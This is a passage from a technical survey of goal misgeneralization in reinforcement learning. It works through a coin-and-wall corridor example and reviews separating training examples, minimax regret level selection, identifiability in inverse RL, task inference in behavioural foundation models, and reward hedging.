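A designer can check this criterion before collecting any rewards, because ψ and φ come from experience data. The corridor agent already has unlabelled experience of layouts with the coin in cell 1, so it needs no new exploration, only reward labels for a few of those arrivals.

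### When separating examples are rare

The criterion is either met or not, but a learning algorithm's result also depends on how often the separating examples occur. A goal event is any arrival at the coin, the wall or both, and a share p of goal events are separated. In half of the separated events the agent reaches only the coin and gets reward 1, and in the other half it reaches only the wall and gets reward 0. Exact regression recovers the reward weights (1, 0) for any p above 0.

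Gradient descent takes longer. With a step size of 0.5, each update is

ŵ ← ŵ + 0.5 · average of (r − φ · ŵ)φ

Averaging over the three kinds of goal event splits the error into two independent parts, the error in the sum of the weights and the error in their difference. The difference determines the goal. The error in the sum shrinks at the rate 2 − 1.5p, and the error in the difference shrinks at the rate p/2. After n steps, a fraction (1 − p/4)ⁿ of the error in the difference remains.

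The last column of the table gives the final fit when the designer adds a ridge penalty, 0.01 times half the squared length of the weights, to half the mean squared error. With this penalty, the fit recovers only a fraction (p/2)/(p/2 + 0.01) of the true difference, however long training lasts.

| Share of goal events separated, p | Steps to correct 90% of the difference | Final weights with ridge penalty |
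|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 4,600 | (0.54, 0.45) |
| 0.02 | about 460 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.2 | about 45 | (0.95, 0.04) |
| 1 | about 8 | (0.98, 0) |

The problem is hard to detect from the training loss. At p = 0.02, two training steps starting from zero weights reduce the mean squared error by more than 99% but leave the weights close to (0.5, 0.5). A designer who stops training at that point gets almost the same agent as a designer with no separating examples.

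The agent's behaviour can become correct well before its weights do. If it starts from (0.2, 0.8) and trains with p = 0.02, it chooses the coin from cell 3 after 94 steps and from every starting cell after 116. The ridge solution (0.75, 0.25) also gives correct behaviour in the five-cell corridor, since the agent prefers the wall only when the wall is at least 11 steps nearer. At p = 0.002, however, the penalized agent still walks to the wall from cell 4.

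When the rewards are noisy, the difference between the weights is harder to estimate if separating examples are rare. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the data contain N goal events, the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√(Np). With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 goal events, it is 0.22 at p = 0.02 and 0.07 at p = 0.2. The standard error of the sum is about 0.02 in both cases. More data now help estimate the difference, but only to the extent that they add separating examples.

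Shah and colleagues describe a trained network that had the information it needed but still learned the wrong goal. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earned reward for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on short episodes, when monsters were usually present, kept preferring shields after the monsters were gone, even though it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Agents that always preferred shields also did well in those short episodes. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, generalized correctly.

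### The order of training

The calculation above is for training data that include separating examples from the start. Designers often add these examples later, in a second stage of training, which can change the result.

In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents, each training stage is a projection that moves the feature weights in the direction of the current goal's features until they give that goal its full value. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn. In the corridor, a first stage with the coin at the wall moves the coin and wall weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A second stage with the coin alone raises only the coin weight, giving (1, 0.5), because nothing in that stage lowers the wall weight. In the reverse order, the coin alone gives (1, 0), which already gives the coin at the wall its full value, so the second stage changes nothing. Alternating between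 the two stages also moves the wall weight toward zero, halving it each round.

The trained agents showed both effects. Features valued in the first stage kept their value after a second stage that did not involve them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order seems to explain fairly little of the variation. The experiments used only one random seed per agent.

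### Goals learned from demonstrations

In many tasks nobody records rewards, but an expert can demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the expert's behaviour. As with regression on correlated features, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

A common assumption is that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus, of size λ, for varying its actions. It then takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Under this assumption, the rewards that explain a policy π are exactly those of the form

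r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. One expert therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states.

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment supplies a second equation of this form, and both must give the same r. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test. Let |S| be the number of states, and suppose the reward is linear in d linearly independent features. The unknowns are the two functions v and the d reward weights, 2|S| + d numbers in all. The two experts determine the weights exactly if the matrix of equations has rank 2|S| + d, meaning it contains that many independent equations. If some combination of the features is constant, the highest possible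 rank is one lower, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the expert's behaviour. A matrix with that rank determines the weights up to that constant.

Restricting the reward to a few features can make it identifiable when it otherwise would not be. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest, with 400 states and two experts facing different amounts of random variation in productivity. Without features, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for identification. With three features (the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment), the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the experts determined the weights exactly.

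The model failed the test without features because nothing the firm does affects productivity. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward when the state includes a variable that the agent's actions do not affect. The coin's position in the corridor is such a variable. A demonstrator never chooses where the coin lies, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it would rather have the coin in cell 1 or in cell 5.

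Experts' behaviour can leave parts of a reward undetermined and still be enough to train an agent in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues' second main result gives the condition for this. Suppose a designer infers a reward from two experts and uses it to train an agent in a third environment. Every reward compatible with the two experts gives optimal behaviour there if and only if watching a third expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward further. In the rank test, the third expert adds |S| unknowns, and the rank must rise by exactly |S|, so that the new equations determine only the new unknowns. Like the span criterion, this condition concerns only the parts of the reward that matter for the new decisions.

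They tested the result in a gridworld with 400 states, where random wind pushed the agent and made the reward impossible to identify. After four experts, each with a different wind distribution, further experts added nothing. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under wind distributions that none of the experts had faced. In the investment model, two experts were enough to predict behaviour in a third environment where productivity varied far more, even without the three features.

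Demonstrations from two experts in a single environment can also identify a reward if the experts discount the future differently and the actions have sufficiently different effects. This would not help in the corridor's training layout, where the agent reaches the coin and the wall at the same time whatever the discount factor. The demonstrations would have to include a layout with the coin moved.

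The rank tests assume that the designer knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing them may not be enough when the designer has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment. In the second, only one action in one state has an effect, changing the chance of the next state by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above 0. But when β is small, the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly, and an agent trained on it performs very badly in a third environment. As with a very small p, the information exists but is too weak to use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with a measure of the angles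 between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. Two experts in sufficiently different environments guarantee approximate transfer to any dynamics, while a single expert guarantees it only for small changes in the dynamics.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, without restrictions on the reward, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may have different optimal policies from the true reward under another. This holds for a wide class of models of the expert. For many models, even a slightly different discount factor removes the guarantee that the optimal policies match.

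A designer who can choose the environments can try to pick ones that reveal the missing directions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that repeatedly selects an environment and asks the expert to demonstrate in it. The reward is linear in known features. After some initial demonstrations in every environment, the learner selects the one that would reveal most about the directions still poorly determined. Their bound on the agent's loss in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions that matter in the new environment but that no available environment reveals, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it. In the corridor, (1, −1) is such a direction if the coin lies at the wall in every available environment.

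In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random there, which showed that all the reachable cells were worth the same. When all the environments provided the same information, choosing among them did not help. The experiments covered only small environments in which the learner could compute everything exactly. An earlier method, from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also selects environments for demonstrations, but Villin and colleagues note that it has no such guarantees.

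Prior assumptions can also narrow down the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes or the fewest features. They give an efficient algorithm that finds the fewest changes exactly. Neither assumption would help in the corridor, because the coin alone, the wall alone and a single merged feature each explain the demonstrations with one feature and no changes.

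### Training where regret is highest

Minimax expected regret training automatically searches for situations missing from the training data, whereas the methods so far require a designer to know them or at least have a list to choose from. An adversary selects the levels, such as mazes or corridor layouts, where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this objective with the usual one, maximizing average return. Their first theorem, described earlier, shows that a policy can pass the usual training and still pursue the proxy when separating levels are rare, because it loses at most 1 in each separating level and nothing in the others.

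Under the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within a tolerance ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best under every distribution of levels, including one in which every level separates the goals. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level, and so in every mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

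In the corridor, "always right" has a regret of 0 in every layout with the coin at the wall and 1 when the agent starts in cell 2 with the coin in cell 1. An adversary would select that second layout until the agent learned to turn left. This amounts to raising p in the earlier calculation, and raising it from 0.02 to 0.2 cuts the number of steps by a factor of ten.

The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything that distinguishes the levels, because there may then be no single policy that does well in all of them. The choice of regret also matters, because an adversary that minimizes return would favour levels that no agent can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze task, around 80% of the levels the adversary kept in most runs were unsolvable, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels.

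#### The maze experiments

For their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid with random walls.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the agent needs one key per chest. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy is to value keys for themselves.

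They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on separating levels. The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. Agents trained this way needed about 10% separating levels to generalize correctly in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun.

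The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and train mainly on those with the highest estimated regret. Prioritized level replay fills the store from the ordinary training distribution. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of one useful level. When 1% of levels were separating levels, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly in Cheese in the Corner, while domain randomization still failed. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one separating level in 100,000.

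Longer training was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% separating levels, domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. This slow improvement resembles the slowly learned direction in the corridor's regression, although these networks learn actions directly rather than fitting reward weights.

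Another test, relevant to the size of features, varied the number of copies of each position in the agent's input. In Cheese on a Dish, the input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust when the share of separating levels was small. Extra copies of the dish's position made agents trained this way much more likely to pursue the dish, while the regret-based methods were much less sensitive to the number of copies. Duplication also has an effect in the corridor's regression, where duplicating the wall feature increases the wall's share of the predicted reward.

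#### Where it failed

The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst level, but in practice the adversary could not always do this. Prioritized level replay can only reuse separating levels that it has already drawn, so it failed when they were too rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys, so it could not create separating levels when the training distribution had none. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL generalized correctly even when the training distribution had no separating levels, but this relied on the designer choosing an edit that moved the right object.

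Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure in Keys and Chests. When the best possible return can't be calculated, an algorithm has to estimate it, and here the estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. Separating levels contain few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by luck. The algorithm therefore underestimated the agent's regret in the levels it needed for training. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

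The researchers kept the walls and the starting point fixed and moved the cheese to 122 positions. Some of the more robust agents succeeded in most positions but failed in a few.

### Costs and the need for correct labels

The computing times below are for single training runs in the maze experiments, on one A100 graphics processor.

| Approach | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of separating levels | 40 to 60 minutes per run | The share is large enough, about 1% to 10% in the mazes |
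| Longer training on rare separating levels | Over seven times as many steps, for a small gain | Some separating levels already occur |
| Minimax regret training | 80 to 110 minutes per run | The adversary can find or create separating levels and estimate regret |
| Demonstrations in several environments | An expert's time in each | The expert is close to optimal for the true reward, and the environments differ enough |
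| Prior assumptions about the reward | Very little | The assumptions distinguish the goal from the proxy |

Adding a fixed share of separating levels is the simplest option when the designer knows the likely proxy. When the proxy is unknown but a simulator can generate varied levels, minimax regret training is worth using, even though it takes about twice the computing time. Demonstrations make sense when an expert can perform the task more easily than anyone can write down its reward.

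The first three approaches also need the reward to be correct in the rare levels. In the corridor, suppose a fraction q of the separating examples are mislabeled, with a reward of 0 for the coin alone or 1 for the wall alone. If the errors affect both kinds of example equally, exact regression gives the coin a weight of 1 − q and the wall a weight of q. At q = 0.5, the separating examples provide no information about the goal, and at q = 1, the agent learns to value only the wall. The common examples cannot correct this, because they fit any weights that add up to 1.

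Designers usually write and check a reward function with ordinary situations in mind, so errors are more likely in unusual ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in separating levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. Minimax regret training could make such errors worse. If the reward function wrongly rewarded reaching the wall whenever the coin was elsewhere, an agent that went to the coin would appear to have high regret, and the adversary would keep selecting those layouts until the agent went to the wall. Demonstrations avoid explicit labels, but Villin and colleagues show that the expert's mistakes add an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

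## Inferring or hedging the reward weights after training

If the training data leave the reward weights undetermined, a designer can correct them later without retraining any skills. In the corridor, this means replacing ŵ and keeping ψ. Behavioural foundation models are designed to work this way, which makes them the closest existing systems to the corridor model.

### A policy for every weight vector

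An agent that uses GPI has a finite list of policies. A behavioural foundation model instead has one network that takes a weight vector z as an extra input and behaves differently for each z. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random z and treats φ · z as the reward. It updates the predictions ψ(s, a, z) with the Bellman equation for successor features and moves the policy towards

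π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, z) · z

No real reward enters at this stage. When a designer later supplies a task, a regression of rewards on features gives the task vector, which plays the role of ŵ:

ŵ = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The agent then follows the policy for z = ŵ. If the reward is linear in the features and training went perfectly, this policy is optimal.

The model usually learns its features without rewards too. HILP, one common method, arranges them so that the distance between two states' features reflects how hard it is to get from one state to the other. Forward-backward representations (FB) approximate the successor representation as a product of two smaller factors, which provide both the features and their successor features.

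In the corridor, such a model's policy would be to go to the coin for z = (1, 0), go to the wall for (0, 1), and pace between the inner cells for (−1, −1). But if every label came from a layout with the coin in cell 5, E[φφᵀ] would be a multiple of the all-ones matrix, which has no inverse. Published experiments mostly avoid this problem because researchers typically compute the reward for 10,000 or more states drawn from the model's varied training data, so the labelled data are about as broad as the training data. When least squares fails in these experiments, it usually has a different cause.

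### Why least squares can pick the wrong policy

Least squares minimizes the average squared error in predicted reward, but the agent's behaviour depends mainly on which states have the highest predicted reward. When the features cannot express the reward exactly, the weights with the lowest average error can still give the highest predicted reward to the wrong states.

| Kind of step | Number | Features | True reward | Predicted by least squares, ŵ = (0.40, 0.08) | Predicted by (0.4, 0.3) |
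|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Occasional | 9 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Goal | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

The least-squares weights have a total squared error of 0.57, but they rank the common step above the goal. The weights (0.4, 0.3) have almost twice the error but put all three kinds in the right order. Least squares fits the goal poorly because only one of the 100 examples shows it.

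*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* corrects this with a method called BLS. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, starts from the least-squares solution, and reduces the loss

log Σ_G exp(−φ · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ · z) + λ · E[(φ · z − φ · ŵ)²]

The first term is large when some state in G has a low predicted reward, and the second is large when some state in N has a high one. The third term keeps the predictions close to those of least squares. In the example above, the first two terms raise the second weight and lower the first weight, which moves the goal up the ranking. The procedure takes 500 gradient steps and about a second on one graphics card.

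The features, successor features and policies stay frozen, so any change in performance comes from the task vector alone. In one medium-sized maze, a simulated four-legged robot with FB features reached its goal in 77.5% of attempts with least squares and 88.8% with BLS. BLS raised average success across nine navigation and manipulation tasks for all five kinds of features tested, including from 31.1% to 39.1% with HILP and from 32.6% to 45.3% with the newer TD-JEPA. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

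It did not help everywhere. With FB features, success fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in a large maze and from 50.3% to 49.2% in another medium-sized maze. On a task of moving a single cube, results fell slightly with HILP features and from 19.5% to 13.3% with ICVF features. When the robot had only images as input, success in one maze stayed at or near 0% with every kind of feature and either fitting method. Perhaps none of the frozen policies could solve that maze, in which case no choice of task vector would have helped.

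Adding features made least squares worse. With HILP in the first maze and a fixed number of labels, the success rate of least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, while that of BLS fell only from 87.7% to 79.6%. Least squares may do worse because a larger set contains more near-duplicate features, and the labels only weakly determine how to divide the reward among them.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) reweights each labelled example in the fit to reflect how often the chosen policy would visit that state. No single correction to the fit is best for every task. With FB features, this one averaged about the same as least squares (40.2% against 40.8%), but on one manipulation task it raised success from 7.6% to 33.5%, where BLS reached only 9.6%.

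### Searching the frozen policies

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether a trained model already contains better policies than the one regression selects. They let the agent act in the new task and receive rewards, and adjusted only its task vector, which has hundreds of components, compared with the policy network's millions of parameters.

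One of their methods, ReLA, divides the value of a policy into two parts:

Q = ψ · ŵ + (value of the leftover reward r − φ · ŵ)

One method moves the task vector in whichever direction raises the sum of two parts. The model already supplies the first part, and a small new network learns the second. The other method, LoLA, tries several task vectors near the current one, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and moves towards those that earned more reward than the rest. LoLA needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

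Across 64 tasks and four kinds of model, these searches improved performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. Retraining the whole policy network made performance drop sharply at first, and the humanoid agent lost its skills almost immediately.

Sikchi and colleagues also searched among the frozen policies for three million steps, using either the true reward or the reward predicted by the fitted weights ŵ. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results, which means that much of the original shortfall came from the fitted weights. But searching with the predicted reward also brought gains of 10% to 15% for two of the models when the search used only the original dataset. There was therefore a competence gap as well, since the policy for ŵ was not quite the best one even for the reward that ŵ predicts.

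These searches depend on the agent encountering useful rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes each on its nine tasks, where the agent gets a reward signal only at the goal. ReLA averaged 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, both below the 28.7% of plain least squares. This may be because an agent that rarely reaches the goal learns little from 20 attempts.

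### What a better fit cannot fix

Sikchi and colleagues name two causes of error in the fitted weights: features that do not suit the task and data with too few rewarded states. Noise in the labels is a third cause. In all three cases, a better method could use information already in the labels, or more data of the same kind would help.

Neither is true when two features always occur together. Suppose BLS in the corridor gets labels only from layouts where the coin is at the wall. The high-reward set then contains only (1, 1) and the low-reward set only (0, 0). Least squares starts the weights at (0.5, 0.5), which predicts every reward exactly and ranks the two kinds of step correctly. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so every gradient step changes both equally and the agent still values the coin and the wall alike. The leftover reward that ReLA would learn is zero on every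 labelled step.

ReLA and LoLA could correct the corridor agent, but only because they collect new rewards. If the agent reached the wall without the coin, it would receive a reward of 0 instead of the 0.5 it had predicted.

### Choosing which rewards to observe

When an agent can observe rewards after deployment, it can also choose actions that will tell it more about the task. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, developed a method for this called OpTI-BFM. After each step, it updates a ridge estimate of the weights:

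V = λI + Σ φφᵀ and ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ φr

The matrix V records how much evidence the agent has in each direction. With suitable assumptions about the noise, the true weights lie with high probability in the ellipsoid

(w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ β²

where β sets the level of confidence. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data have covered and wide in the others. The agent then chooses the policy that would be best under the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid, which means maximizing

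ψ(s, z) · ŵ + β √( ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z) )

The first term is the estimated value of the policy for z, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty about that value. An optimistic agent therefore tries a policy that might be very good. It either earns a high return or learns that the policy is worse than its optimistic estimate.

Suppose the corridor agent has reached the coin at the wall ten times and uses λ = 0.01. Its estimate of the reward weights is close to (0.5, 0.5). The uncertainty, before multiplying by β, is 0.32 for the reward of (1, 1) and 7.07 for the reward of the coin alone. Now the coin moves to cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3. Both ends have the same estimated reward and the same bonus, so the agent may go to either. If it goes to the coin and receives 1, the new estimate of the weights is (0.990, 0.010). If it goes to the wall and receives 0, the new estimate is almost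 identical to that one, so a single visit to either end is enough to determine the weights.

If the wall feature had been twice as large in training, the agent would go to the wall first, because it would predict a reward of 0.8 there and 0.2 at the coin. It would miss the reward in one episode and then go to the coin. An agent that acts on a fixed ŵ would repeat the mistake in every episode.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the agent's total regret over n episodes grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks like d/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proof assumes perfect successor features, a reward that is linear in the features apart from noise, and an exact solution to the maximization. It covers only a version that changes its task vector once per episode, although changing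 it at every step worked faster in experiments.

In tests on three simulated bodies with four tasks each, OpTI-BFM took five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match a model whose task vector came from 50,000 labelled samples. LoLA, starting without labels, improved more slowly. A simpler variant of OpTI-BFM drew a task vector at random from the currently plausible ones instead of choosing the most favourable. It was clearly slower on one of the three bodies.

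When the reward changed during an episode, the standard version struggled to adapt because its old observations had made it too certain. Giving older data less weight solved this, but giving it too little left the agent uncertain for so long that it could settle on poor behaviour.

### Hedging without new labels

If no rewards arrive after deployment, or if mistakes would do too much harm for the agent to learn by trial and error, it can look for behaviour that is acceptable under every plausible set of reward weights.

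This is possible in the corridor if an episode continues after the agent reaches one end. Suppose each end counts only on the first visit, the coin lies in cell 1, and the agent starts in cell 3. The agent can reach the coin on its second step and the wall on its sixth, which gives ψ = (0.9, 0.59). The table compares this with the alternatives for all non-negative weights that fit the training data.

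| Behaviour | Successor features | Value if only the coin counts | Value if only the wall counts | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall only | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coin, then wall | (0.9, 0.59) | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Wall, then coin | (0.59, 0.9) | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Both, in random order | (0.745, 0.745) | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 on average |

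The guarantee of 0.59 for a fixed order holds only if the weights are non-negative. The weights (−3, 4) also fit the training data, and under them going to the coin and then the wall is worth −0.34. The random order does not need this assumption, because its expected successor features are a multiple of (1, 1), which lies in the span of the labelled data. Its expected value is therefore 0.745 under every perfectly fitting set of weights, though any single episode may still turn out badly.

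#### Treating the designed reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply hedging to rewards that a designer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. Their model assumes that a designer with true weights w* is more likely to write weights w̃ if an agent that follows w̃ does well in the training environment:

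P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ contains the total features that such an agent would collect in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be among those the designer could have written.

If the designer considered only the layout with the coin in cell 5, φ̃ has two equal entries whatever weights the designer writes, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of the true weights. Even writing (0, 1) would give the agent no evidence that the wall matters more than the coin, because (1, 0) would have produced the same behaviour.

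Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward under these probabilities amounts to using the average weights, which wastes the information about uncertainty. They instead sample sets of weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward across the samples. In one experiment, two sensors always agreed on the terrain type during training. In the test map, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. An agent that took the written reward literally could head for the lava if it was nearer than the target, while the hedging agent went to the target, on which both sensors agreed.

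The method also reduced visits to lava when the agent had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It worked less well when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier that labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for the agent to find weights that matched the intended behaviour and to estimate their uncertainty.

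Worst-case planning needs a reference point. In the version of the corridor where the episode ends at the first end reached, going left, going right and pacing from cell 3 all have a worst case of 0. If the agent measures reward relative to going right, going left has a worst case of −0.9, so the agent goes right, but if it measures reward relative to going left, it goes left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the average features from training worked best as a reference in their experiments, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

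The worst case can also be computed separately at each step or once over the whole path. Computing it at each step was much more robust in their experiments, probably because a small sample of weights rarely contains one that is bad for every kind of terrain at once. But in the corridor, the per-step version removes the benefit of visiting both ends. The worst weights are (0, 1) at the coin and (1, 0) at the wall, so the total is 0. This version can find a place where both features occur together, as in the sensor test, but it assigns no value to collecting them one after the other.

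#### Several hypotheses in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run to the right-hand end. Their algorithm, ACE, first learned from normal levels which situations gave reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving reward, and produced two hypotheses that both fitted the training data. In one, the reward was for reaching the right-hand end, and in the other it was for reaching the coin.

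A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two hypothesized rewards. For another agent, a person looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis, which supplied one bit of information. The researchers then measured how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
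| Average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Since moving right at random already collects most coins, the standard agent's 59.13% is weak evidence that it seeks them. The prudent agent's gain is modest but required no new labels. It averages the candidate weights, which does not optimize for the worst case. In the corridor, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), the same weights as the minimum-norm fit. An agent with these weights visits both ends if it can, but if the episode ends at the first one, it goes to whichever is nearer. The person's choice provides the information that a separating example would.

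ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how it forms its hypotheses. They tested it on one game, where two hypotheses were enough and one of them was correct.

#### The worst case over correlated rewards

Liu and colleagues train a policy for the worst reward function that has a given correlation r with a known proxy. With G and χ² defined as before, the worst-case improvement over the reference policy is

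r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

and the algorithm maximizes this quantity. A policy scores well if it raises the proxy reward without changing its behaviour in ways that the proxy does not reward.

The true reward can be arbitrarily low on steps that the reference policy never takes, so if that policy covers only the training corridor, the method would treat every step in the new layout as potentially disastrous. A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a sum of known features with non-negative weights. This assumption lets evidence from one layout apply to another, just as it does when the corridor agent visits both ends. It also lets a designer see which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

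The tests covered traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gardening game and language-model training. Both versions generally had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. In the language-model test, averaging several reward models brought only a limited improvement. Models trained on the same data may share an error, which averaging would not remove.

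#### The price of caution

A hedging agent gives up some reward when its original guess was right. If only the coin counts, going to the wall first earns 0.59 instead of 0.9. If the true weights are (2, −1), going straight to the coin and staying away from the wall earns 1.8, while visiting both in random order earns 0.745 on average. The guaranteed reward also shrinks with distance. From the middle of a 21-cell corridor, the nearest end is worth at most 0.387, and visiting both in a fixed order guarantees only 0.047.

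Caution can also keep an agent away from good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential, which would mean seeking labels again instead of only hedging.

All these guarantees depend on the agent having the right features. Suppose the reward in training came from a lamp beside the coin, and the agent has no lamp feature. If the lamp is missing from the new layout, visiting both ends earns 0 instead of the guaranteed 0.59. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they evaluated policies on rewards with features absent from training. The version that relied on known features lost part of its advantage, while the general version hardly changed. The more general method is safer against missing features, but it gives the agent less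 reason to act in places the reference policy never visited.

### When the skills do not carry over

Correcting or hedging the weights is useful only if ψ remains accurate. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that behavioural foundation models can lose their skill when trained in several environments at once. The first test used a grid in which each cell had a different reward, and rearranging the cells created a new environment. The models adapted to new rewards over six episodes in a single arrangement, but failed almost completely when the training data included several arrangements.

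A policy that cannot tell which environment it is in learns actions that compromise between all of them. Grigsby and colleagues therefore added a network that estimates the current dynamics from recent experience and passes the estimate to the policy. They tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. The table gives the average error in the humanoid's joint positions, so lower is better.

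| Training | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Many environments | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Many environments, with an estimate of the dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Under familiar dynamics, the estimate removed about 70% of the extra error from training in many environments. It helped less under unfamiliar dynamics.

Their full system, MetaBFM, combines this estimate with ordinary training on whatever rewards are available. At test time it can either follow rewards as it learned to in training or fit a task vector. The researchers trained it to control thousands of variations of a walking body, rewarding only forward walking. With a fitted task vector, it also made progress on walking backward and crouching, whereas an agent trained only to follow rewards did not adapt to either.

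On robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM matched ordinary training on the 45 tasks it had practised but failed on five new ones in both modes. When the researchers instead tested it on reaching positions it had already visited while exploring, fitting a task vector worked increasingly well over many episodes, in the five new environments as well as the old ones. This suggests that it lacked the skills for the five new tasks and that a better task vector would not have been enough.

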